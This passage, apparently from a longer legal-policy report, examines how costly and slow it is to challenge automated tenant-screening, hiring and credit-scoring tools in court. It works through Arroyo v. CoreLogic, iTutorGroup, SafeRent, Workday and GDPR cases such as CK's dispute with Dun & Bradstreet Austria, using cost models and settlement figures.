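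Even a very low ratio backed by thousands of applicants would not be enough to prove liability. The ratio is evidence of the size of the effect, but the first step also requires the claimant to prove that the defendant's practice caused it. The company can then defend the practice as necessary. A low ratio does give the company a reason to settle, and a lawyer can consider it before taking the case.

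Winning a disparate impact claim also pays less. Under Title VII, a worker who proves that an employer discriminated on purpose can receive compensation for distress and, in some cases, punitive damages. Congress made neither available for disparate impact. A rejected applicant can get back pay, but usually not if the employer shows that it would have rejected her anyway.

### The evidence she doesn't have

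A claimant can't calculate an impact ratio from her own result alone, because the calculation requires everyone's results. Arroyo had this problem with another of her claims, that CoreLogic's demand for a power of attorney had a disparate impact on disabled people. Her lawyers argued that disabled people made up 11% of Connecticut's population and 100% of those harmed by the policy. But Mikhail was the only person in the harmed group. CoreLogic said no other conservator had ever asked it for a file, and the courts rejected the claim without a trial.

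To do better, a claimant has to get other applicants' results through discovery. In a case like Arroyo's, the landlord has its settings and final decisions, while the vendor has the criminal records and a matching process it regards as proprietary. Landlord staff typed in an applicant's name, date of birth and address, so an expert working from those entries would have had to estimate who was Latino, probably from surnames and neighbourhoods. The vendor's expert could dispute that estimate.

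The third step of the test requires more work from the expert. To show that a less discriminatory practice would have served the landlord equally well, Arroyo's side might have rerun past applications with shorter look-back periods, or without charges that never led to a conviction, and then compared how the accepted tenants behaved. For a hiring model, the expert might have to train a different model and test whether it predicts performance equally well.

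At an assumed $400 an hour, 100 hours of an expert's work costs $40,000, slightly more than the average payment before litigation in the EEOC's figures. A worker who wins under Title VII can recover expert fees from the employer, but the expert usually expects to be paid long before the case is won.

### Eight years against CoreLogic

Arroyo and the Fair Housing Center sued CoreLogic on 24 April 2018, two days before the second anniversary of the refusal. The Fair Housing Act allows two years for a private suit. WinnResidential had already settled, so CoreLogic, the vendor, was the only defendant. Arroyo had lawyers from two non-profit organisations and a private firm, a team few individuals could have paid for.

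The act makes it illegal to refuse to rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" one, because of race or national origin. One question was whether a company that screens tenants for a landlord makes housing unavailable. CoreLogic failed to get the case dismissed early on. In 2020 the judge threw out the disability claims but sent the race and national origin claims to trial, partly because the two sides disagreed about whether landlords could see the full criminal records. The trial took ten days, spread between March and November 2022.

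Each side had evidence about who made the decision. CoreLogic had advertised that "an accept/decline leasing decision is delivered to your staff", and a WinnResidential regional manager testified that he thought CrimSAFE decided who qualified. Arroyo's lawyers, Dunn, Webber and Kirschner (2023), emphasised in *Page Proof Principal Brief of Plaintiffs-Appellants, Cross-Appellees* that an applicant with a bad result got no home unless the landlord took extra steps to override it. But WinnResidential had chosen which offences counted and how far back to look, and the report instructed staff to check the record and follow the landlord's own policy. CoreLogic also showed that CrimSAFE flagged 6% of applicants over a period when its unfiltered product found records for 14%, so the filter spared many people with old or minor records.

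In July 2023 Judge Vanessa Bryant ruled that the landlord made the decision and that CoreLogic's connection to it was too weak. She didn't believe the regional manager, who remembered little and contradicted a more senior colleague. She therefore rejected the claim without having to decide whether CrimSAFE disadvantaged Latino applicants or, if it did, whether anything justified that.

Mikhail did win on the credit-reporting claim. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a company to give a person his file if he provides "proper identification", but it doesn't define that phrase, and few courts had interpreted it. The judge held that CoreLogic broke the law from June to November 2016 by demanding a power of attorney that Mikhail could not give. He couldn't prove any loss, so she awarded him $1,000 in statutory damages, which don't require such proof, and $3,000 in punitive damages. CoreLogic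 also had to pay his lawyers, but only for work on this claim, and they had to account for their time in six-minute units.

A more specific regulation might have helped. It requires certain national reporting agencies, when they can't verify a person's identity, to tell that person exactly which documents to send. But Arroyo's lawyers raised it only in a late reply brief, and they did not prove that it covered CoreLogic or gave individuals a right to sue.

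### What the appeal decided

Both sides appealed. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit heard the case in November 2024 and ruled on 20 February 2026.

The court first held that the Fair Housing Center had no standing, meaning it had not suffered the kind of injury needed to sue in federal court. The Center had spent money investigating CoreLogic, helping people and changing its training courses, but under a 2024 Supreme Court decision, an organisation can't gain standing by choosing to spend money opposing a defendant. The claim on behalf of Black applicants ended too, because only the Center could represent them; the Arroyos are Latino. Non-profits can still provide lawyers for a harmed person, but the ruling makes it harder for them to sue in their own name when nobody affected is willing to.

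The Center had tried to withdraw its claim five months after the hearing. CoreLogic objected to the Center withdrawing without paying costs, and the court refused to allow the withdrawal, saying it came too late to save anyone time or money. Other advocacy groups must now deal with the precedent.

The court agreed with Arroyo that the Fair Housing Act doesn't exclude any type of defendant, so a screening company like CoreLogic can be liable in principle. But she had to show a direct link between CoreLogic's conduct and the refusal, and showing that a refusal was foreseeable was not enough. WinnResidential had configured the program, chosen the relevant records and made the final decision, so the harm came at least one step after anything CoreLogic did.

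Arroyo also relied on a doctrine that holds someone responsible for manipulating another person into a biased decision. The court found that the doctrine didn't apply, because WinnResidential was following its own policies and CoreLogic had given it accurate information. The Second Circuit Civil Rights Blog's *No disparate impact liability against third-party criminal screening company servicing apartment building* (2026) concedes that a layperson might still partly blame the screening.

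The ruling is persuasive when the landlord controls the filter's settings. It would be less persuasive when a vendor designs a score and chooses what counts towards it, because the landlord may not know why an applicant scored badly and so can exercise little judgement of its own. Claims against two such vendors, the tenant-scoring company SafeRent and the recruitment software company Workday, survived early attempts to dismiss them, though in both cases the claimants sued as a group.

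The court also reversed the credit-reporting award. Arroyo never sent a certificate with a visible seal, even after CoreLogic told her plainly what it needed, so she couldn't show that the earlier, impossible demand had kept her from getting the file. She lost the $4,000 and the basis for making CoreLogic pay her lawyers.

The case against CoreLogic lasted seven years and ten months and ended nearly ten years after the refusal. The family's 2017 complaint to the state agency got them a home together and a $50,000 settlement from the landlord, but they got nothing from CoreLogic. Nobody ruled on whether CrimSAFE had a discriminatory effect.

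### An applicant with two birth dates

The iTutorGroup case began with much cheaper evidence. The company hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. In early 2020 Wendy Pincus, who was over 55, applied with her real date of birth, and the software rejected her immediately. About a day later she sent the same application with a more recent birth date and got an interview, according to HR Dive.

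The EEOC (2023) alleged that iTutorGroup programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and that it turned away more than 200 qualified applicants this way. Federal law forbids employers to reject people aged 40 or over because of their age, with narrow exceptions. If the allegation was true, proving discrimination did not require an impact ratio, an expert or a debate about business necessity.

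But even this case took more than three years. Pincus filed a charge, the EEOC tried to negotiate, and it sued in May 2022. According to the court file in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc*, the agency was still trying to serve papers on a Chinese company in the group that December, when a judge threatened the EEOC with sanctions for inactivity. iTutorGroup also argued that its tutors were independent contractors, whom the age discrimination law doesn't protect. The two sides planned to spend the first phase of discovery on that question and the second on the rejected applicants, but they settled in August 2023 before reaching the second phase.

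iTutorGroup paid $365,000. If 200 people had shared it equally, each would have received $1,825. The settlement, *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc* (2023), left the division to the EEOC, so some people may have received more. The company admitted nothing and had already stopped hiring American tutors. Pincus didn't have to pay the government's lawyers, which matters because few private lawyers would have taken on three companies for a share of one tutor's lost earnings.

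Her birth-date test worked so well because the software allegedly applied a fixed cut-off to a single field. The same test would reveal less about a model that weighs hundreds of details, some of which, such as graduation year, also indicate age. Changing only the birth date might not change the decision, and the applicant would need many paired applications to find a pattern.

### Vague law or hidden evidence?

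If CoreLogic and WinnResidential had told Arroyo everything they knew on the day of the refusal, she could have dealt with the shoplifting charge that spring, and WinnResidential might have reconsidered before she needed an agency or a lawyer. If she had still sued, she would not have had to argue about who could see the records, and the statistics would have been cheaper. But she would still have faced the question of whether a screening company makes housing "unavailable", which the parties disputed from the first motion in 2018 to the final ruling in 2026.

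Now suppose instead that the law had been precise and the evidence had stayed hidden. Three weeks before Mikhail was refused, the federal housing department issued guidance that landlords could not justify excluding people because of arrests without convictions. CoreLogic emailed its customers about the guidance eleven days after it was issued. If Congress had turned it into a flat ban covering landlords and screening companies, Arroyo would have needed only her son's report to prove the breach, and would not have had to prove anything about Latino applicants in general. But she would still have spent eight months trying to find out what the record was.

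In her case, secrecy accounts for most of the delay before she complained, and unsettled law for much of the time in court. Her incomplete forms, her lawyers' late use of the regulation and the 15-month wait for the appeal ruling also slowed her down, and would have done so under any law. In a suit over a hiring model trained on data, I expect hidden evidence to cause a larger share of the delay, because the claimant would need the model or its results to show how it treated people like her.

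Precise wording would not necessarily have helped Arroyo either. She argued that CoreLogic should have left older records and charges without convictions out of its database. In response, the appeals court cited a precise rule in the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which lets companies report charges less than seven years old.

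## Can people share the cost by suing together?

People who sue together can share the cost of the work their cases have in common. Most of the work Carmen Arroyo's lawyers did in her case against CoreLogic would have been the same if a thousand other tenants had sued with her. They would still have needed only one ruling on whether a screening company can make a home "unavailable", one set of company records and one expert to measure how the program treated Latino applicants. Only the facts about her son Mikhail, such as his pending charge and her phone calls, were specific to him.

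### How many people it takes

The rejected applicant in the earlier example faced $60,000 in costs for a 0.4 chance of winning $30,000. Part of that $60,000 goes on things every applicant would need, such as the company's documents, an expert and the argument over what reasonable care requires. The rest goes on her own facts, such as her qualifications and what she lost. If K is the shared part, c is her own part and N people sue together, then

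cost per person = K/N + c

Her claim is worth $12,000 on average before costs, so she gains only if she pays less than that. The table shows her average gain or loss under two ways of dividing the same $60,000 cost, assuming each side pays its own lawyers.

| People suing | $50,000 shared, $10,000 individual | $45,000 shared, $15,000 individual |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$48,000 | −$48,000 |
| 10 | −$3,000 | −$7,500 |
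| 25 | $0 | −$4,800 |
| 100 | +$1,500 | −$3,450 |
| 1,000 | +$1,950 | −$3,045 |

If each person's individual costs are $10,000, 25 people are enough to break even. If they are $15,000, no number is enough, because that is more than each claim is worth. Companies also spend more when they have more to lose. If that made the shared costs ten times as large, people with $10,000 of individual costs would need a group of 250, still a small number for a tool that screens thousands.

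In practice, a lawyer usually pays these costs and hopes to recover them from the award or from the defendant. Whether any lawyer will take the case therefore depends on how the likely recovery compares with the costs.

Suing together can also help with proof. One of the invented hiring tools in the last section passed 30% of white applicants and 27% of Black applicants, so about 300 of the 7,300 rejected Black applicants lost an interview because of the gap. Nobody can tell which 300, so an applicant suing alone can show only a 4% chance that she was one of them, and civil courts normally require more than 50%. As a group, the applicants can show that about 300 of them lost interviews and ask the court to divide the compensation among all 7,300. American judges have been wary of this approach. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the US Supreme Court rejected a plan to try a sample of claims and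 apply the results to everyone else.

### When an algorithm makes claims alike

Legal scholarship on AI lawsuits describes two opposing effects on people's ability to sue together. The first, the homogenising effect, arises when one system replaces many human decision-makers. In *Dukes*, women accused Walmart of sex discrimination in pay and promotion, and wanted to sue on behalf of about 1.5 million employees. The court held that they had too little in common, because thousands of managers had made the decisions, each using their own judgement. If Walmart had run every promotion through one program, the women could have tested that program for discrimination.

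The differentiating effect arises when a company that used to treat everyone the same starts using software that treats people differently. A misleading statement on a company's website misleads every reader in the same way. If a chatbot replaces the web page, each customer gets a different answer, and a court may have to read each conversation.

Lawmakers influence which effect is stronger when they choose what duty a company has. Whether a company tested a hiring tool with reasonable care has the same answer for every applicant. But if the company must give each person a meaningful explanation, the explanations and the reasons behind them may all differ. CK's right to an explanation would therefore be harder to enforce jointly than a duty to test, even though both are open-ended standards.

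Companies often argue that their software only recommends and that a person decides. CoreLogic beat Arroyo with a version of this argument. Tenants have also sued RealPage, whose software suggests rents to landlords, along with some landlords. The defendants have said that each landlord was free to reject the suggestions, while the tenants say landlords had little real choice. If the companies are right, the tenants' claims again depend on thousands of separate decisions.

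### Louis v. SafeRent

Mary Louis applied for a flat in Massachusetts with a housing voucher, a public subsidy that would have paid 69% of her rent. The property manager rejected her because of a low score from the screening company SafeRent. She had a record of paying rent on time, and she ended up in a flat in a high-crime area that cost $200 a month more, according to Jurimatic's case summary, *Mary Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC, et al*. SafeRent was formerly CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, the company Arroyo sued, according to *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al* by Cohen Milstein, one of Louis's law firms.

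SafeRent's score ranged from 200 to 800 and relied heavily on credit history and evictions but ignored vouchers, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*. Louis and another tenant, Monica Douglas, sued in May 2022 on behalf of voucher holders whom landlords had refused because of their scores. They alleged that the scoring shut out voucher holders, especially Black and Hispanic ones.

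SafeRent argued that housing discrimination law didn't cover screening companies, but a federal judge in Massachusetts let the housing claims go ahead in July 2023, the same month CoreLogic beat Arroyo at trial. The tenants had alleged that landlords relied on SafeRent's score alone, and Cohen Milstein says that landlords could not adjust it. In Arroyo's case, WinnResidential had chosen the settings that excluded Mikhail. SafeRent and the tenants settled before formal discovery, and the judge approved the deal in November 2024, two and a half years after the suit began.

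The people harmed by SafeRent's scoring formula were hard to identify because the company kept no record of applicants' race or vouchers. It had given more than 18,000 Massachusetts applications a score too low for an "accept" recommendation, and estimated that between 3,300 and 4,200 people belonged in the case. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum in Support of Their Unopposed Motion to Certify the Classes* (Webber, Corman, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) describes the solution the tenants' lawyers negotiated. An administrator would write to all the low-scoring applicants, and anyone who had held a voucher could claim by sending a form with either documents or a sworn statement. That reduced each tenant's individual cost, c in the formula, to the time it takes to fill in a form.

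The money came to $2,275,000:

| Part of the settlement | Amount |
|---|---|
| Payments to tenants (what the fund has left after the next two items) | about $1,020,000 to $1,045,000 |
| Awards to Louis and Douglas for their work on the case | $20,000 |
| Notices and claims handling (projected) | $110,000 to $135,000 |
| **Settlement fund** | **$1,175,000** |
| Lawyers' fees | $1,077,547.68 |
| Lawyers' expenses | $22,452.32 |
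| **Total** | **$2,275,000** |

The fee figures come from the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Attorneys’ Fees and Costs* (2024). The settlement agreement lists the fund as $1,175,000. Jurimatic's figure of $1,750,000 can't be right, because the fund and the lawyers' $1.1 million add up to the $2,275,000 total.

If every eligible tenant had claimed, each would have received between $240 and $320 on average, less than two months of Louis's extra rent. If one in ten claimed, the average would be roughly $2,400 to $3,200. Tenants who belonged to both the group of voucher holders and the group of Black or Hispanic voucher holders were due one and a half times the ordinary share.

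### What it would have cost Louis alone

American courts often calculate legal fees by multiplying the lawyers' hours by their hourly rates. The result is called the lodestar. According to Jurimatic, the tenants' lawyers claimed a lodestar of $1,525,744.40 and expenses of $23,805.76, about $1.55 million in all. At an assumed average of $600 an hour, the lodestar represents about 2,500 hours of work. That work included nearly a year of research before the suit, the dispute over dismissal and the settlement talks, but no formal discovery or trial.

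Divided among 3,300 to 4,200 people, $1.55 million comes to between $370 and $470 each. For Louis alone, it would equal about 645 years of extra rent at $200 a month. A suit for one tenant would have been simpler, with no class to define or notify, but even a tenth of the cost would equal about 64 years of her extra rent. She could also have claimed for distress, and federal housing law lets a tenant who wins recover reasonable lawyers' fees, so these comparisons overstate what she would finally have paid. Somebody would still have had to risk the money, though. Her lawyers, from two non-profit organisations and a private firm, advanced the expenses and would have received nothing if they had lost.

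### Did the case mainly pay the lawyers?

Critics of class actions often object that lawyers collect large fees while the people they represent receive small cheques. That is true of this case if only cash is counted. The lawyers received $1.1 million, 48% of the total, and tenants were left with about 45% after the cost of running the settlement.

The lawyers nevertheless received only about 71% of what they had claimed for their time and expenses. If they thought they had an even chance of winning when they started, they could expect about 35 cents for each dollar of work. The deal also limited the familiar abuse in which a company offers the lawyers generous fees in return for a cheap settlement. Webber and colleagues state that the two sides negotiated fees last, and that any part of the $1.1 million the judge refused would go to the tenants instead of back to SafeRent. Webber and colleagues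 had an obvious interest in presenting the deal well, but a judge reviewed the terms, and no class member objected.

SafeRent also agreed to changes that the cash amount doesn't reflect. For five years, it may not give landlords a score for an applicant with a voucher, or a recommendation based on one, unless the National Fair Housing Alliance or a similar body has validated the score for voucher holders. Landlords using SafeRent's other scoring models must certify that an applicant has no voucher before getting a score. The judge kept the power to enforce the agreement for five years after SafeRent confirmed the changes.

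SafeRent's estimate of the class covered about 40 months. At the same rate, about 5,000 to 6,300 Massachusetts voucher holders would receive a low score over five years without the change. If the change saved one in ten of them $200 a month for a year, they would gain between $1.2 million and $1.5 million, at least as much as the whole fund. One in ten is a guess and could be too high, because landlords still receive a report with the underlying information and can refuse an applicant over her debts without a score.

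The case resolved almost nothing for future tenants, which is a stronger criticism than the size of the fees. SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing, and no court ruled on whether the score discriminated or whether landlords needed it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024) also bars anyone from using the settlement as evidence that such a case could go forward as a class action if the defendant fought it. Class members who didn't opt out gave up their claims over the score, even if they threw the letter away. Most voucher holders lost nothing by this, because they would never have sued, but a tenant who had lost a great deal and had a lawyer ready might have done better suing alone.

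### Mobley v. Workday

The SafeRent suit covered applicants in one state, and the parties agreed on a class. The suit against Workday, a recruitment software company, covers far more people, and Workday disputes that they belong in one case.

Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday and was rejected every time. One rejection came in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. He filed a charge with the EEOC in 2021 and sued in 2023. He alleged that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WFTV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026).

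Suing Workday, the developer, saved Mobley from suing more than 100 employers, but he first had to show that employment law could apply to a company that hadn't been hiring. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 and allowed him to rewrite it. In July 2024 she ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if, as he alleged, they had given it the job of rejecting candidates.

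In May 2025 the judge preliminarily certified a collective action on the age claim. At this stage, applicants need only be plausibly alike for others to be told about the case and allowed to join. The company can ask the judge to reconsider once both sides have exchanged evidence. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, and that the group might include hundreds of millions of people, but the judge did not accept the group's size as a reason not to notify them.

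Applicants had until March 2026 to opt in, and more than 15,000 did. That is a large group compared with those in the table above, but a tiny share of those eligible, about one in 6,700 if 100 million people could have joined. The SafeRent class included tenants automatically, but applicants here had to act to join, and many would not have known which companies ran their applications through Workday.

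In mid-2026, Workday again failed to get the suit dismissed (Hill, 2026, *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit*). The judge also kept the California law claims because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the group by decertifying the age collective. In a second filing, it opposed Mobley's request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings and links to them. The proposed classes would include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers over six years. Mobley challenges three features: one compares a CV with a job posting, another measures how well an application matches a vacancy, and the third finds past applicants for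 recruiters. Workday says two different companies built them, that they were trained on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. More than 11,500 organisations use its software.

To belong in the collective, each of the 15,000 people who applied through Workday's software has to show that it scored, sorted, ranked or screened her. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined. If Workday is right, the applicants did not all face the same algorithm. An applicant is unlikely to know whether the software assessed her, and Workday or the employer holds the records that could show it, so she depends on discovery even to prove that she belongs in the case.

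The argument isn't decisive. Some features may have worked much the same way for many employers, and the judge could divide the applicants by feature or by employer instead of ending the group case. Smaller groups would still be large enough to share the cost of an expert. Applicants to employers that switched the features off or ignored the results have a much weaker case for being included.

*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that the hearing is set for 9 March 2027 and that decertification would turn the collective into individual suits. Using the invented figures above, 15,000 people suing separately would spend a total of $900 million to win an expected $180 million, so nearly all of them would give up. Mobley filed his charge more than five years ago, and no court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

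### Barriers to suing together

Many people sign away the right to sue jointly before any dispute arises. The online sellers Dickinson describes require customers to arbitrate individually and rule out class claims. They can do this because the US Supreme Court upheld such clauses in consumer contracts in 2011 and in employment contracts in 2018. Job and rental applicants are in a somewhat better position than employees because many have signed nothing, but an employer or landlord can put the same clause in an online application form. An AI developer that has no contract with the applicant will usually find it harder to rely on such a clause.

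Courts also disagree about which workers to notify of a collective action. A judge ordered the travel nursing agency Aya Healthcare to notify 400,000 workers of a collective action over pay before deciding whether they had to go to arbitration, according to Law360's *Aya Health Tells 9th Circ. It Needn't Seek Suits Against Itself*. The company has asked the federal appeals court that covers California, where Mobley sued, to undo the order, arguing that it amounts to making the company solicit lawsuits against itself. Workers bound by arbitration may gain little from a notice, but it may be the only way the others learn of the case.

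Class actions have also become harder to certify. Since *Dukes*, judges have expected more evidence that members share a common problem before they let a class proceed. In a suit over an algorithm, this evidence tends to come from an expert who has studied the software, so the lawyers must pay for much of the work on the class's behalf before they know whether the judge will certify it. If the judge refuses, the firm bears the whole cost and has only one client's claim left.

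### Joint suits in Europe

Claimants in most of Europe also risk paying the other side's costs, which makes sharing more valuable, but large joint suits for money are newer there. The GDPR lets people authorise non-profit organisations to act for them, and countries can allow these organisations to act without anyone's authorisation. The Court of Justice confirmed in 2022 that Germany's federation of consumer organisations could sue Facebook's owner, Meta, without finding a particular user to represent. The federation won in Germany's highest civil court in March 2025, more than ten years after a Berlin court first ruled on the dispute. It had sued to change how Facebook informed users about sharing their data, so the judgment brought users no money.

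The EU's Representative Actions Directive, adopted in 2020 and applied since June 2023, requires every member state to let approved organisations sue for compensation as well as for an order to stop a practice. The directive covers breaches of the GDPR, and the EU's AI Act extended it to breaches of that Act. An organisation that loses pays the other side's costs, while the individuals it represents normally pay nothing. Each country may decide whether people opt in or opt out, but people living in other countries must opt in.

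CK could benefit from such a suit because she was a consumer refused a phone contract. A rejected job applicant might not, because the directive protects people acting outside their trade or profession, and looking for work may not qualify. The applicant would then have to rely on the GDPR's own rules or on national law. This gap matters because employers' tools are among the systems most likely to treat thousands of people the same way.

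Since 2020, the Netherlands has let organisations claim damages for a whole group. Group members who live in the country are included unless they opt out. In August 2020, a foundation called The Privacy Collective sued the software companies Oracle and Salesforce over online tracking. A court dismissed the case in 2021 because the foundation had not shown enough support from the people it claimed to represent, and an appeal court revived it in 2024. By then, the parties had spent nearly four years on whether the foundation could sue. No European court appears to have awarded damages in a representative action over an automated refusal.

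The same practice can harm people differently, even when it is applied uniformly. In the United Kingdom, the consumer campaigner Richard Lloyd tried to sue Google for secretly tracking about four million iPhone users, and suggested damages of £750 each. The Supreme Court stopped him in 2021 because the data protection law then in force required him to prove what each user had suffered, which was the expense he had hoped to avoid. The GDPR also requires claimants to show some damage, so a suit over thousands of refused contracts could run into the same difficulty.

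Someone also has to pay the costs of a group suit up front. European non-profits rarely have millions to spare, and lawyers often can't work for a share of the award, so organisations turn to third-party funders, investors who pay for a case in return for part of the proceeds. The directive lets countries allow this, with safeguards against funders steering the case for their own ends. Germany caps the funder's share at 10% in its version of these suits. The cap leaves more money for consumers when a case goes ahead, but it also prevents many cases from going ahead.

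Suppose a funder thinks a case has an even chance of winning, and each side spends €1.5 million, roughly what the SafeRent lawyers claimed. If the case wins, the funder recovers its costs and takes 10% of the award. If it loses, the funder pays both sides' costs, €3 million. To break even on average, the funder needs a potential award of at least €30 million. If each refused customer claimed €240, as CK might have, the case would need 125,000 of them.

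## What has it taken to enforce the GDPR's rules on automated decisions?

Individuals and small groups brought the cases behind Europe's main rulings on automated decisions, and three disputes produced most of those rulings. CK wanted to know why an automated check had stopped her from getting a phone contract. A woman in Germany wanted the credit agency SCHUFA to explain her score after a lender refused her. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola wanted to know how software was managing and dismissing them. All of them won on the main points, but each case took about three years or longer.

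### Articles 22 and 15

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has given explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

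Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets a person ask a company whether it makes automated decisions about her and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. The company normally has a month to reply, or three if the request is complex. A European can therefore get this information while she is still deciding whether to sue, which could save her the cost of a hopeless case, whereas an American claimant usually gets it only through discovery, after she has sued.

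The link between Articles 15 and 22 gives companies a way to avoid both. If an employee had a real say in the refusal, Article 22 does not apply, and the company can argue that it does not have to explain the logic under Article 15 either. Article 15 requires the information "at least in those cases", so the person refused can argue that it is owed in other cases too, but the meaning of that phrase would also be in dispute.

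| Open wording | What the two sides argue about | Guidance so far |
|---|---|---|
| "decision" | Whether a score counts, or only the lender's final answer | The Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling of 2023 |
| "solely" | Whether an employee's approval takes the case outside Article 22 | Regulators' guidelines look for someone with the authority and competence to change the result |
| "similarly significantly" | Whether the refusal matters enough | The GDPR's preamble gives two examples: refusing credit online and recruiting without human involvement |
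| "necessary" for a contract | Whether the company could have decided another way | Disputed, and the subject of a proposed amendment |
| "meaningful information about the logic involved" | Whether the explanation is good enough | The Court of Justice's ruling in CK's case in 2025 |

The preamble's mention of recruitment helps rejected job applicants more than anything else in the table, because it spares them from having to argue that a rejection affects them significantly enough for the rules to apply. They still have to argue that the decision was based "solely" on automated processing.

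### What a breach is worth

Constangy's *European Court of Justice rules on compensation and right to access under GDPR* summarises the case in which the Court of Justice first explained what Article 82, the GDPR's right to compensation, requires. Austrian Post had used an algorithm to estimate people's political leanings from social and demographic information. One man, upset at the party it had assigned him, sued for €1,000.

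In May 2023 the court held that, to get compensation, a claimant must prove a breach, some damage, and that the breach caused the damage. The damage need not be serious. In September 2025 the court added that fear or annoyance can count as damage if the claimant proves it. In that case, a bank had sent a message about a job applicant's salary to the wrong person. National courts set the amount of compensation. Germany's highest civil court has suggested about €100 for people who proved only that they lost control of their data when strangers collected it from Facebook.

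At €250 an hour, €100 pays for 24 minutes of a lawyer's time. Anyone who wants more has to prove a larger loss and show that the GDPR violation caused it, which is difficult. A company's failure to explain a refusal, for example, does not cause the refusal. To recover the value of a lost job or loan, an applicant would have to show that the decision itself broke the GDPR, perhaps because it relied on wrong data, and that a lawful decision would have been in her favor. She would usually have to do this in a civil court and risk paying some of the company's costs if she lost.

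### CK's five stages

CK first complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the agency that had assessed her, to explain the logic of its assessment. The company challenged the order in the Federal Administrative Court, arguing that it had trade secrets to protect. In a final ruling, the court found that the company had breached the GDPR by not giving CK meaningful information, or at least by not giving good enough reasons for withholding it.

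The company then disclosed nothing more. According to *ECJ*, an article on the news site heise online, it pointed to the data it had already given her, which showed that her credit was very good. If that was true, the refusal made no sense, and she still did not know what had gone wrong.

CK asked the Vienna city administration to enforce the ruling. It refused, and she took the city to the Vienna Administrative Court. On 11 February 2022 that court asked the Court of Justice for guidance on what the company had to do in practice. An adviser to the Court of Justice gave an opinion in September 2024, and the judges ruled on 27 February 2025, just over three years after the request.

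CK had proved that the company owed her "meaningful information", but her win was hard to enforce because nobody had determined what that meant. The officials and judges she asked to enforce it had to interpret the standard again. If the duty had been precise, such as naming the five factors that lowered her score most, the city could have compared the company's letter with the ruling. An open-ended standard can therefore make a claimant pay for two rounds of proceedings, one to establish the breach and another to establish what would put it right.

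CK's opponent was better equipped to litigate. The Court of Justice of the EU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) lists one lawyer for CK and four for the company. The number of lawyers listed is a poor measure of spending, but the company had more reason to spend than CK did, because it would have to apply the Court's answer to everyone it scored.

The route she took was cheap in some ways. Complaining was free, the Court of Justice charges no fees and can grant legal aid, and parties to Austrian administrative cases normally pay their own costs, so she did not have to fear a bill for the company's four lawyers. But the same custom meant that she could not expect to recover her own costs by winning. In the formula for the value of a lawsuit, the damages D, the share of costs recovered s and the opponent's costs L were all roughly zero, which leaves

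expected value = −C

Her chance of winning doesn't affect the calculation. Assuming 80 hours of a lawyer's time at €250 an hour, C would be €20,000, while the dispute was over a €240 phone contract. Only someone who cared about the answer for its own sake, or whose lawyer did, would have carried on.

### What counts as an explanation

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her an algorithm is not enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. The consumer law blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that a detailed description of every step would fail for the same reason.

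The court suggested that it might work to tell her how much different data would have changed the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator accepts anyone who scores at least 500 and CK scored 480. The agency could tell her that three changes of address in two years had lowered her score by 35 points, and that with one address she would have passed. She could then check whether she had moved three times. If the agency had confused her with somebody else, she would find out quickly, without an expert.

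This is much more definite than "meaningful", but the court said only that such information could be appropriate, so companies are free to try something vaguer. Lawyers also differ in how they summarise the ruling. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) describes a duty to provide detailed information on the data and formulas. Helbing, in *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, finds no general obligation to disclose the algorithm, which is closer to the court's summary. A company that follows Helbing could easily end up in another dispute with a customer who has read Taylor Wessing.

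### Who looks at the trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. An Austrian statute supported this argument by generally excluding access where an answer would endanger a company's secrets. The privacy blog datenschutz notizen identifies the provision as section 4(6) of Austria's data protection act. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

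A company that claims secrecy must now give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the claimant may see. This moves an expensive job from the claimant to a public body. She no longer has to prove that a document she has never read contains no real secret, and the company can't end the dispute just by claiming secrecy.

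The ruling doesn't remove the cost of enforcement, though. An authority needs staff who can understand a scoring model, and the review adds another stage to a process that already took CK through five bodies. She also has to argue her case without seeing the disputed information. The consumer law blog calls the ruling a first step, since consumers still have no direct right to see the weights that agencies give to different data.

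The Court of Justice interprets EU law and leaves the dispute itself to national judges, so its ruling sent the case back to the Vienna court. The ruling had wider effects sooner. On 11 March, twelve days after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), reached the whole industry at almost no cost by writing to the trade body for credit agencies to draw its members' attention to their duties.

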